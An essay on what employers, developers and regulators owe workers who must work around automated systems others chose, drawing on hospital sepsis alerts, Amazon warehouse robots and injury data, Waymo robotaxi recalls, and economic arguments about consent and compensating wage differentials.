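# What Is Owed to Workers Who Must Work Around Automated Systems They Did Not Choose

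## Who works around automated systems chosen by others

Many people now work with or around automated systems that someone else chose. Hospital software flags patients who may be getting worse, robots carry shelves across warehouse floors, and driverless cars pass through junctions where police officers direct traffic. An *affected worker* is a person whose job requires working with or around an automated system that others chose to deploy. What employers, manufacturers and public authorities owe affected workers is a question partly for labour law and safety engineering and partly for moral philosophy. The answer depends a good deal on how the worker comes into contact with the system.

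### A nurse, a picker and a police officer

Adam Hart was working in the emergency room of a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when the computer system flagged a new arrival for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospital protocol required him to give a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Hart examined the patient further and realised the patient was on dialysis, with kidneys that could not cope with that much fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who said to follow the protocol anyway. According to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient got a slow infusion instead only after a nearby physician stepped in.

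Hart's relation to the software is *use*, meaning that the worker uses a system the employer supplies. The hospital chose both the system and the protocol. The protocol probably mattered more, because a flag on a screen is only advice unless a rule requires workers to follow it.

Patients stand to gain most from software of this kind. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a heart rate that climbs over six hours from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125. Only the last reading sets off an alarm, whereas a model can combine small changes with the nurse's notes and the patient's history. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he also worries that companies build clinical tools without nurses' input and then hand them to nurses. There is some evidence that such software helps patients.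 *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of software that called a hospital's rapid response team automatically. Fewer inpatients died with the system in place, and the team got more calls. This is an association, and other changes in the hospital could explain part of it.

When an alert is wrong, the patient may be physically harmed, and the nurse may be blamed because he gave the fluids himself. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. But a nurse at least knows he can complain to a supervisor, the hospital's management, or a union if there is one. Complaining sometimes works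 better than it did for Hart. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital, for example, won protections concerning AI in their new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

A picker in a robotic warehouse stands at a station while a wheeled robot brings her a shelving unit. A screen shows her which item to take. She lifts it out, scans it and drops it into a bin. The robot then leaves, and the next one is already waiting. She does not operate the robots and receives no recommendations from them that she could reject. Her relation to them is *pacing*, in which a system sets the speed of the work or forms the environment in which it is done.

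The company that runs the warehouse chose the robots and gains from more orders per hour. Customers gain from quicker delivery. The picker also gains, because she no longer walks miles of aisles, but she bears any strain the faster repetition puts on her body. Complaining to her employer is fairly simple if her employer runs the warehouse, but less so if a staffing agency sent her there. It may also be unclear who set the pace, because it depends on software settings, staffing levels and targets that different managers control.

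Pacing also happens outside warehouses. Wells and Park open with a night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. A scheduling system has put her on a shift she asked not to work, and all week she has found nobody on the staff who can override it. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Because Susan is a composite, her story can't show how common such shifts are, but it does show that a worker can use an alert from one system at midnight while being in the building only because another system scheduled her.

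A police officer directing traffic by hand may now have to direct a car with no driver. In November 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, filed a recall to improve how its cars respond to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces the recall to a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the car stopped as directed, then set off again once its view of the officer was blocked. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before filing the recall.

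A human driver would usually wait, more from common sense than because of any rule. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social activity as well as a legal one, full of nods, waves and improvised order, and that this was always going to be the hard part for driverless cars.

The officer's relation to the taxi is an *encounter*, in which another organisation's system enters the place where she works. Waymo chose the car and the streets it serves. Waymo and its passengers gain, and other road users may too, since the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the officer may be safer among Waymo's cars than among ordinary ones. But she and everyone else in the junction still bear the risk of the failure that led to the recall. It is also unclear whom she can complain to, since her sergeant cannot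 change the software and she is neither Waymo's employee nor its customer.

### Rights against one's own employer

People who encounter outside systems are easy to overlook because labour law mostly consists of duties that employers owe to their own staff. The European Union's rules are a fair example, and are generous by international standards. *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's briefing for members of the European Parliament, sets out the main ones. A framework directive obliges employers to protect their workers' safety and health in every aspect related to work. The AI Act requires employers only to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system and to ensure human oversight of it. Further safeguards cover only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps. A traffic officer could use rules like these to demand training or better equipment from her police force,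 but the force did not choose the taxi and cannot repair it.

One exception is section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people they do not employ, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks that their business creates. That duty would cover an officer in the road, but it would not give her any say over whether the cars were introduced.

Public safety regulators can also protect workers quickly where labour law does not. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The department's spokesperson called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" and mentioned the construction workers present. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November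 6 and three more on November 9. The company says none of them caused a collision or an injury. Road crews therefore got strong protection before anyone was hurt, but they got it as members of the public and at the regulator's discretion, not through a labour right. A road worker could not have insisted on it, whereas a nurse at Allegheny General can point to a clause in her contract.

On November 6, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared from the road. A Waymo car edged towards a gap beside their vehicles. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the officers closed the gap by parking in front of the car, which then went back into line. A worker on foot could not have blocked the car this way.

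Air traffic controllers are in both positions at once. They *use* the radar displays and conflict warnings that their employer provides, and they *encounter* the automation aboard aircraft. Manufacturers build that automation, airlines buy it and regulators approve it, while the controller can speak to the crew but does not control the equipment. If an aircraft's collision-avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend, international rules require them to comply even when the controller has told them otherwise. The controller must not try to change the flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the same rules relieve the controller of responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre. Aviation at least has rules on who is responsible for what when a worker's judgment differs from an automated system's output,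 guidance that Wells and Park find missing in hospitals.

### How common these systems are

The figures vary widely with the question asked. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). *Algorithmic management* is software that fully or partly takes over managers' tasks, such as drawing up rotas or checking the speed of work. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%.

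These numbers are high largely because the definition is broad, as the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* acknowledges. A firm counts if it has a shift-planning program, even one without AI. Adoption also varies by type of tool. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had software that instructs workers, while 35% had software that evaluates them. In the United States, more than three-quarters of managers surveyed reported that their firms had at least ten of the fifteen kinds of tool on the researchers' list.

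The figure is much lower when the question is narrower. About one in four European workplaces uses algorithms or AI to make decisions that affect employees' working lives, according to *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most current applications assist human managers rather than replace them, though they often make the work more intense. It also found that EU-wide surveys measure adoption inconsistently, so the gap between 79% and one in four is not evidence of a trend.

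None of these sources measures how often workers encounter automated systems chosen by others. The OECD asked managers about their own firms' software. Workers were asked in the European Working Conditions Survey, the source for Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), whether a computer program carries out certain tasks. A traffic officer who spends the afternoon dealing with driverless taxis could truthfully answer no. The nearest figure for her case is the size of the fleet that Waymo recalled, 4,488 vehicles, but it doesn't show how many officers and road crews encounter them.

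### Developers, deployers and kinds of control

A *developer* is the organisation that builds a system, and a *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use. In hospitals these are usually different. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, hospitals across the United States widely adopted a sepsis-prediction tool developed by the health-records company Epic. A nurse who thinks the model itself is faulty can complain to the hospital, which did not build it. Waymo is both developer and deployer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator about an earlier recall, records that Waymo owns all the vehicles that might have the defect.

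*Voice* is any recognised way for workers to influence a decision. Its weakest common form is *consultation*, a duty to hear workers before deciding, but not to agree with them. Managers at almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey said their firms consult workers or their representatives about management software. *Co-determination*, a stronger form, is a legal rule that certain decisions need the agreement of workers' representatives. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some American hospital groups, including Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic, let staff shape which AI tools the groups buy and how the tools work. Elsewhere, according to Scientific American, nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against unregulated algorithmic tools. People tend to protest when they have no recognised way to influence decisions or have stopped trusting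 the one they have.

Voice concerns decisions about a system, which are separate from control over what happens in the moment. To *override* a system is to act against its output or command, or to replace it with a human decision. Hart tried to override the sepsis protocol but could not, although the physician could. *Stop authority* is the recognised power to halt a machine or process without first asking permission, as when any worker on a line may press the red button. A police officer's raised palm carries stop authority over a human driver because the law backs it. The law may be just as clear for a driverless car, but the signal has no effect unless the software detects it.

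### Interests and rights

An *interest* is something that makes a life go better or worse, while a *right* is a claim that others have a duty to meet. The picker has an interest in a slower pace, a shorter commute and a more cheerful supervisor, but it would be odd to say that somebody owes her all of these. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that a right in this strict sense always corresponds to someone else's duty, so anyone who asserts a right should be able to say who has to do what. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), connected rights to interests by arguing that a person has a right when some part of her well-being is reason enough to hold others to a duty.

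Given this distinction, workers cannot establish a right simply by showing that a system makes their job worse, nor can a deployer refute one by showing that the system does good overall. Suppose Waymo's 95% figure is exactly right, and the officer is safer on average because of the company's presence. Her interests have been served, but that doesn't settle whether Waymo owes her a car that stays put when a van passes between them.

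A right also does not have to be in a statute already. Some rights are legal, and a contract can create them, as it did in Pittsburgh. Others are moral claims that the law may or may not recognise. So it makes sense to ask what the officer can claim even where no labour law mentions her.

A central issue is *imposed risk*, a chance of harm that one party creates for another who has not agreed to it. Does a nurse or a picker, by taking the job, agree to work around machines, including those that arrive years later? What must deployers and developers tell the people who will work around a system, and do those people get a say in whether it is introduced? Who may overrule or stop the system, and what protects a worker whose decision to overrule it, stop it or defer to it turns out to be wrong? Nurses, pickers and officers see failures that may never reach a company's crash statistics, but they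 see them from one ward or one junction at a time. Someone who has to judge whether the system is safe needs to know how much their reports can show.

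## What working around the machines does to people

Whether anyone owes the picker a slower pace depends partly on what the present pace does to her. Automated systems affect the people around them through physical contact, faster and more repetitive work, interruptions, and unplanned extra tasks, and by making decisions that workers would otherwise make themselves. The evidence is very uneven. Employers have to record injuries, so there are many figures for warehouses and a long-running dispute about them, but hospitals seldom have to count how often software interrupts a nurse.

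### Physical contact

In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, releasing the main ingredient of pepper spray. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and 30 more needed treatment at the scene. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' official disclosures, found no mention of harm from AI in the annual reports Amazon filed before and after the accident.

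Contact injuries happen when a person or an object is somewhere the machine's designers did not expect. Warehouses can fence off their mobile robots, but a police officer in a junction has no such protection. For the worker, contact is sudden and usually somebody else's mistake. An assessor can add up injuries and *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, and divide the total by *exposure*, the amount of activity in which they could have happened, such as hours worked or miles driven. A single site may go years without a serious contact injury, so near misses are often more informative, provided somebody records them.

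### Pace and repetition

Robots spare pickers from walking, but walking also gave them a rest, and without it managers can raise the target. According to Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), targets rose from about 100 items scanned an hour to as many as 400 at robotic sites. Cecilia Hoyos, who worked at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, told the reporters that the robots had seemed "so cool". She soon wished she were walking again, because standing alone at a workstation for ten hours and repeating the same motions was harder on her body.

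The typical injury from this work is a musculoskeletal disorder, which is damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints that often builds up over weeks. Work pace is easy to measure because scanners log every item. The American convention for injury rates is to multiply the number of cases by 200,000 and divide by the hours worked, which gives the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year.

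*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) examined whether robots make warehouse work safer, using yearly injury records from 141 robotic and traditional Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that caused workers to miss days of work) and 77% more non-severe ones.

Both results are plausible. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), a summary by Greenwood's university, gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries, and sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems as examples of non-severe ones. The robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks, while people still do the reaching and grasping, and have to do it faster.

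To check whether pace was responsible, the researchers looked at the busiest periods, such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. All injuries tend to rise then because more people work longer hours. So the researchers compared sprains and strains, which hard repetitive work can cause, with cuts, fractures and bruises, at both robotic and traditional centres. Sprains and strains rose by more at the robotic centres. This is fairly good evidence that pace matters, since a general rise in activity would affect every kind of injury. It doesn't rule out other causes, such as inexperience. Reveal found that robotic sites in one region were each taking on 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers before Prime Day in 2019, and people new to the job may strain themselves more easily.

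The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People who worked alongside robots described the job as "not physically exhausting" and better than working at a traditional centre. They also reported targets sometimes two to three times higher, and a routine so repetitive that some burned out while others "zoned out". People who post online are not a random sample of workers, and their posts cannot be used to calculate an injury rate. But the posts do suggest that people at the same kind of site experience both relief and strain.

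### How many minor injuries for each severe one

The two percentages apply to different numbers, so they do not show by themselves whether workers come out ahead. Suppose that a traditional warehouse has 2 severe and 5 non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers. These figures are invented. Applying the percentages gives 1.2 severe injuries and 8.85 non-severe ones. The robots prevent 0.8 severe injuries and add 3.85 non-severe injuries, or about 4.8 for each severe injury avoided. Other starting points, also invented, give quite different answers:

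| Severe and non-severe before | Severe and non-severe after | Change in all injuries | Non-severe added per severe avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 1.2 and 8.85 | +3.05 | 4.8 |
| 4 and 3 | 2.4 and 5.31 | +0.71 | 1.4 |
| 6 and 3 | 3.6 and 5.31 | −0.09 | 1.0 |

Total injuries rise unless severe injuries were originally almost twice as common as non-severe ones. In the first row, the change is an improvement only if a severe injury is, on average, more than 4.8 times as bad as a non-severe one. A broken hip is surely that much worse than a sore wrist, but three days off with a bruised foot is not worse than a shoulder that never fully recovers. Even if the change reduced total harm, that would not settle whether an employer may impose the trade-off on people who have not agreed to it.

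"Non-severe" is also a misleading label. An injury that leaves a picker unable to lift and puts her on lighter duties for six weeks counts as non-severe as long as she misses no work. The Nation (2024) reported an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, which put Amazon's rate of such "light duty" injuries at 5.1 per 100 employees, against 1.6 in the rest of the warehousing industry. Amazon objected that reporting categories are "subjective" and that its competitors report under different codes.

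Employers also have some control over whether an injury counts as severe. If an employer offers an injured worker a desk job the next morning, an injury that would have counted as severe is recorded as non-severe, though she is just as hurt. If robotic centres have more light work to offer than traditional ones, part of the 40% fall in severe injuries and part of the 77% rise in non-severe ones could be the same injuries classified differently. But that would hardly explain the extra sprains at busy times.

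### Why the published figures disagree

Earlier reports seemed to show the opposite of what Burtch and his colleagues found about severe injuries. Reveal obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and calculated that, from 2016 to 2019, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at robotic sites than at others handling small and medium-sized items. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reported a similar gap for 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, over 54% more than at non-robotic ones, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*.

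Most of the conflict probably comes from the definition of "serious". Al Elew and Oh (2020) explain in *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* that Reveal counted injuries that required time off or job restrictions. This category includes all the severe injuries and many of the non-severe ones. In the first row of the table, if every non-severe injury led to restricted duties, serious injuries in Reveal's sense would rise from 7 to 10.05 (44%), even though injuries with missed work fell by 40%. Both findings can therefore be right.

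Amazon said that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both lost-time injuries, which make someone miss work, and recordable injuries, which include anything needing more than first aid, than its other sites. The claim about lost-time injuries agrees with what Burtch and his colleagues found, but the claim about recordable injuries does not, unless conditions changed after 2020 or the company compared different kinds of site. Amazon published neither the rates nor a list of the sites.

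Amazon uses robots mainly in buildings that store smaller items, and keeps larger items in other buildings. Comparing all robotic sites with all non-robotic sites is therefore partly a comparison of light goods with heavy ones, which makes the robots look safer than they are. Other differences could make them look more dangerous. Robotic sites may be busier or have more new staff, and a site whose clinic records every sprain will look worse than one that treats sprains without recording them. Ideally, a researcher would follow the same building, with the same goods and recording rules, before and after the robots arrived.

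Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023) cites a University of Illinois Chicago survey in which 41% of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers reported an injury on the job. That is far above any yearly rate in the official records, but workers may have included injuries from several years and injuries that no clinic recorded.

A second dispute concerns Amazon as a whole. In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, the result of an 18-month inquiry. It draws on 135 interviews with workers, more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, and 285 documents from the company. Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with an average of 4.8 for all warehouses and 5.4 for those with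 at least 1,000 employees.

Amazon prefers the comparison with large warehouses. The committee's staff objected that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses are that large, and that the company runs 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses, so it is mostly being compared with its own buildings. Amazon replied that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. It added that its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its lost-time rate by 75%. The committee's staff accepted that recordable injuries had fallen but pointed out that 2019 was an unusually bad year, 24% worse than 2017.

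The committee has the better argument about the benchmark, because an average made up mostly of one company's figures is a poor test of that company. But none of these numbers isolates the effect of robots, and neither do more recent ones. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of its peers, while Amazon says its worldwide recordable rate has improved by 43% over six years. Both can be true, because Amazon could have improved a lot and still have a higher injury rate than its competitors.

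### Amazon's studies of speed

Project Elderwand, an internal study that Senate staff obtained, estimated how many items a person could pick in a robotic warehouse before the strain on the lower back became too great. The upper limit was 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks, but pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift. The team calculated that each additional 100 items raised the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, and it proposed software that would temporarily stop assigning work to anyone going too fast.

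Amazon tried the software and dropped it. The company says the trial showed that the software was ineffective, which could mean either that slowing down did not prevent injuries or that the software did not slow people down. Testimony by Amazon's own witness in a Washington state case that the tool could not enforce the limit suggests the second. The team had also warned beforehand that the trial would be too small to show any effect on injuries. The trial therefore tells us little about whether a slower pace would protect pickers' backs.

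Another internal team, Project Soteria, found in 2020 that injury risk fell when Amazon suspended discipline for slow work and gave people more time off during the pandemic. In 2022 it proposed slowing work at robotic sites. Company economists then reviewed the team's work, found that workers who handled 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who handled 100, and suggested that some workers were frailer than others.

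The economists acknowledged an obvious weakness in that comparison, which is that people who are already hurt work slowly. One worker told the Senate staff that he had managed 212 picks an hour before a shoulder injury and 55 afterwards. If he later reported another injury, he would appear in the data as a slow worker who got hurt. The economists could not follow individuals over time and did not know what target each person had, so they could not tell whether slowness came before an injury or after one.

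Amazon also points to the Washington case, in which a judge threw out the state's safety citations after six weeks of testimony, ruling that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal and is a reason to doubt that the question is settled, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe. The sprains at busy times, the pickers' logged pace and Elderwand's estimates all suggest that the pace is hazardous, and the economists' comparison is too weak to outweigh them.

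### Interruption and the sepsis alert

In hospitals, the most common burden is an alert that interrupts a nurse during another task. For example, software might recalculate a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from his vital signs, test results and other records. If a nurse enters a heart rate of 112 and this pushes the score past the hospital's threshold, an alert appears.

The nurse may be preparing another patient's medicines when the alert arrives. She stops, walks to the bed, repeats the measurements and asks the man how he feels. If she suspects sepsis, she calls a doctor and takes blood, and the doctor decides whether to order antibiotics and fluid. For patients with very low blood pressure or certain abnormal blood results, American quality rules have called for 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, or 2.1 litres for this man. If the alert is false, the nurse records her reasons,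 goes back to the medicines and tries to remember where she was.

Interruptions of this kind can hurt other patients. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2010) watched 98 nurses give more than 4,000 doses of medicine in two Australian hospitals. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, and about 13% more clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. They counted all interruptions, including those from colleagues as well as machines. A hospital could measure the burden of its own software by tracking the number of alerts per nurse per shift, the share that are correct, and the minutes each one takes.

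In the best-known test of such software, now dated, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) applied the first version of Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and sepsis developed in about one in eight of these. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had left out the local tuning that hospitals are supposed to do first.

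Later work at Michigan helped to explain the gap. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An alert that comes after the doctor has acted counts as accurate but only interrupts the nurse. In 2022, Epic announced a redesigned model that relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and it advises hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records before using it. The 2021 figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a hospital's sepsis software works today.

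Even the criticised model could help when a hospital used it well. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic model's alerts. With the alerts, the typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that the death rate among sepsis patients at two San Diego emergency departments fell by 1.9 percentage points after the departments introduced a different model, which can withhold a prediction when a patient's data are unfamiliar. That was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care may explain part of the drop.

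The largest randomised test used a simple alert rather than AI. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2025) switched on the alert, which was based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, at randomly chosen times across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The 2026 study of automatic calls to rapid response teams found an effect in the same direction.

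The benefit to patients is thus better established than it was in 2021, and much of it may come from getting somebody to the bedside quickly, whatever produced the alert. But staff do the extra walking and checking, and the main outcomes in these studies (deaths, treatment times and days out of hospital) all concern patients.

### Extra work and lost discretion

At Michigan, about 6,130 of the flagged stays did not involve sepsis. If each had led to one alert and ten minutes of checking (an invented figure), the extra work would have totaled about 1,020 hours over the ten months or so that the study covered. That is less than one full-time job in a very large hospital. But a hospital doesn't usually hire another nurse for this, so whoever is on duty does the checking. It becomes unpaid work when it uses up a meal break or pushes record-keeping past the end of a shift. Hospitals could find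 much of this unpaid work by searching their login records for people still typing after they have clocked out.

In warehouses the extra hours are easier to see, because the company schedules and pays for them. Reveal describes shifts going from 10 to 12 hours around Prime Day. The extra hours come when the pace is already highest, which is when they are hardest on a picker's back.

Productivity targets can take away workers' discretion, as can rules like the fluid protocol in Adam Hart's hospital. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how Amazon sets targets for its warehouse workers and checks them against data from the workers' handheld devices. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) notes a similar fear that robots working alongside people will reduce workers' autonomy and allow managers more intrusive control. Workers can lose even a choice as basic as whether to follow their training.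 When Amazon asked employees at its DuPont warehouse in 2018 whether safety training matched the real job, 36% gave an unfavourable answer. A common explanation was that the pace forced them to cut corners or miss their targets.

Discretion is hard to measure from records. A hospital can count how often nurses override alerts, but the count doesn't show whether nurses who follow an alert agree with it or fear being blamed if they ignore it and are wrong. It is better to ask them. National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed about 2,300 nurses and union members in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to score how much care patients need, and of those, 69% said the scores did not match their own assessments. Sixty per cent of all respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

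A larger survey the same year, by the American Nurses Foundation and the consulting firm McKinsey, seems far more favourable. Of about 7,200 nurses, 64% wanted more AI tools in their work, although 61% were worried about accuracy. The union has campaigned against hospital AI and McKinsey advises hospitals on adopting it, so both had reasons to ask the questions they did. The answers are still compatible, because a nurse can want better software and not trust the people who choose it.

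## Whether taking the job amounts to consent

A nurse who distrusts the people who choose her software still agreed to work for them, and she can resign. If her agreement covers whatever the hospital installs, then the risk of a disruptive alert is no more imposed on her than the risk of a punch is imposed on a boxer. Some economists and legal theorists hold roughly this view, and their argument is better than it first sounds.

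### The argument from consent

No employer can list in a contract everything it will want from a worker. Anderson (2015), in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, gives the examples of a machine that breaks down, a colleague who doesn't turn up and a queue that grows too long. Somebody has to decide on the spot who does what, so a job contract is essentially an open-ended agreement to follow instructions. That agreement also covers the employer's choice of equipment. A nurse knows on her first day that the hospital will replace its monitors and software over the years without putting each change to a vote.

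She can also end the agreement. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer who tells someone to type a letter instead of filing a document is like a shopper who asks a grocer for tuna instead of bread. *Survey Article* (Hsieh 2008) cites them as the leading sceptics about whether bosses have any authority at all. Either side can leave and deal with someone else, and workers move for reasons other than money. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas 2025), a review of research on job conditions, reports that 40% of moves between employers in American employment records are to firms that pay less.

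If workers can leave, an employer with a dangerous workplace must pay extra to keep them. The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, and economists call the extra pay a *compensating differential*. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (2023) describes the differential as the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own health and safety. On this account, a picker who stays at a demanding warehouse has decided that the pay is worth the strain. A regulator who slowed the robots, and so lowered her pay, would be overriding that decision for her own good.

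The open-ended agreement, the freedom to leave and the extra pay support one another. Promising to obey instructions nobody has thought of yet would be reckless if workers couldn't leave, and the extra pay is supposed to be evidence that they can.

### Knowledge, timing and the cost of leaving

A job agreement covers only what the worker could reasonably expect when she accepted it, just as a boxer agrees to be punched but not bitten. A nurse who joined a hospital in 2010 could expect new monitors, but she had much less reason to expect a protocol like the one in Adam Hart's hospital, which called for a large dose of fluid when software flagged a patient.

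Pickers who join a warehouse already full of robots have agreed to more than those who were there before the robots, but they can see the machines without knowing what they do to people. Cecilia Hoyos thought the robots were cool until she had to keep up with them. Amazon's warning about pickers' backs was in an internal study, Project Elderwand, and a picker can hardly accept a risk that her employer has measured but not told her about.

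When the system arrives after the worker did, a defender of the argument can say that she consents by staying. David Hume mocked the same reasoning in politics. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he compared it to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining there, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The nurse is better placed than Hume's passenger, because she chose her job and can quit. How strongly her staying indicates consent depends on what she would lose by quitting.

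Hsieh uses economic theory to identify three ways workers can lose by leaving a job. Workers build up skills that are worth more to their current employer than to any other. Employers who can't watch everyone closely may pay above the going rate so that workers have more to lose if they are fired. And looking for another job takes time and money. A ward nurse who knows her hospital's doctors, layout and record system would lose the value of that knowledge by moving. A warehouse picker has less of this knowledge to lose, but she may still not be free to leave, since she may have no savings and the warehouse down the road may use the same robots.

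Anderson points out that most people who leave one boss have to find another. The next boss may have bought the same automated system. A nurse who quits over a sepsis alert could well find one at her next hospital.

Leaving is also a poor way to fix a workplace problem. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted leaving a declining organisation (exit) with complaining to it (voice). Managers can infer from a resignation that something is wrong, but not what. The people who care most about quality also tend to leave first, and their complaints would have been the most useful. If the nurses who mind bad alerts resign, the hospital keeps the ones who click through them. Hirschman still saw a use for exit, since managers listen more closely to people who might leave. But while resigning protects the nurse who leaves, it does little for her colleagues or the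 patients.

### Whether wages pay for the risk

If employers pay for danger, the payment should show up in the data. Economists usually look for it with an equation of this form:

yearly pay = a + b × (deaths a year per 10,000 workers) + adjustments for education, experience and so on

Here b is the extra pay that goes with one more death per 10,000 workers. If b is $900, 10,000 workers together receive $9 million for a risk that will, on average, kill one of them. Economists call that $9 million the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation used $9.6 million in 2015, a figure based mainly on wage studies.

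Estimates of the extra pay for dangerous work are unreliable. Mas describes a 2003 report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which Black, Galdo and Liu tried three datasets and many versions of the wage equation. Small changes altered the results greatly, and many versions implied that dangerous jobs paid less. Published estimates look more consistent partly because researchers and journals favour results that seem reasonable. When the Department of Transportation reviewed 15 wage studies, it dropped two partly because their values were "implausibly high".

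One of the more careful studies, by Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), used Brazilian records that cover workers, their employers and all deaths. Before any adjustment, one more death per 1,000 full-time workers was associated with wages about 16% lower. After adjusting for education, occupation, industry, experience and race, it was associated with wages about 32% higher. Adjusting for each worker's fixed characteristics cut this wage premium to about 4%, and also adjusting for differences between employers raised it to about 19%.

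The most likely reason for these swings is that jobs form a ladder. Jobs at the bottom are unsafe, unpleasant and badly paid, while those higher up are both safer and better paid. So dangerous jobs probably do pay somewhat more than otherwise similar safer ones, but that is little help to a worker at the bottom.

A report from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with close ties to unions, argues for stronger safety regulation and notes that researchers have found larger premiums for white, native-born, unionised and better-paid workers than for Black, immigrant, non-union and worse-paid ones. If the premium were simply the price of a risk, it should not depend so heavily on who was taking it, so bargaining power is the more natural explanation.

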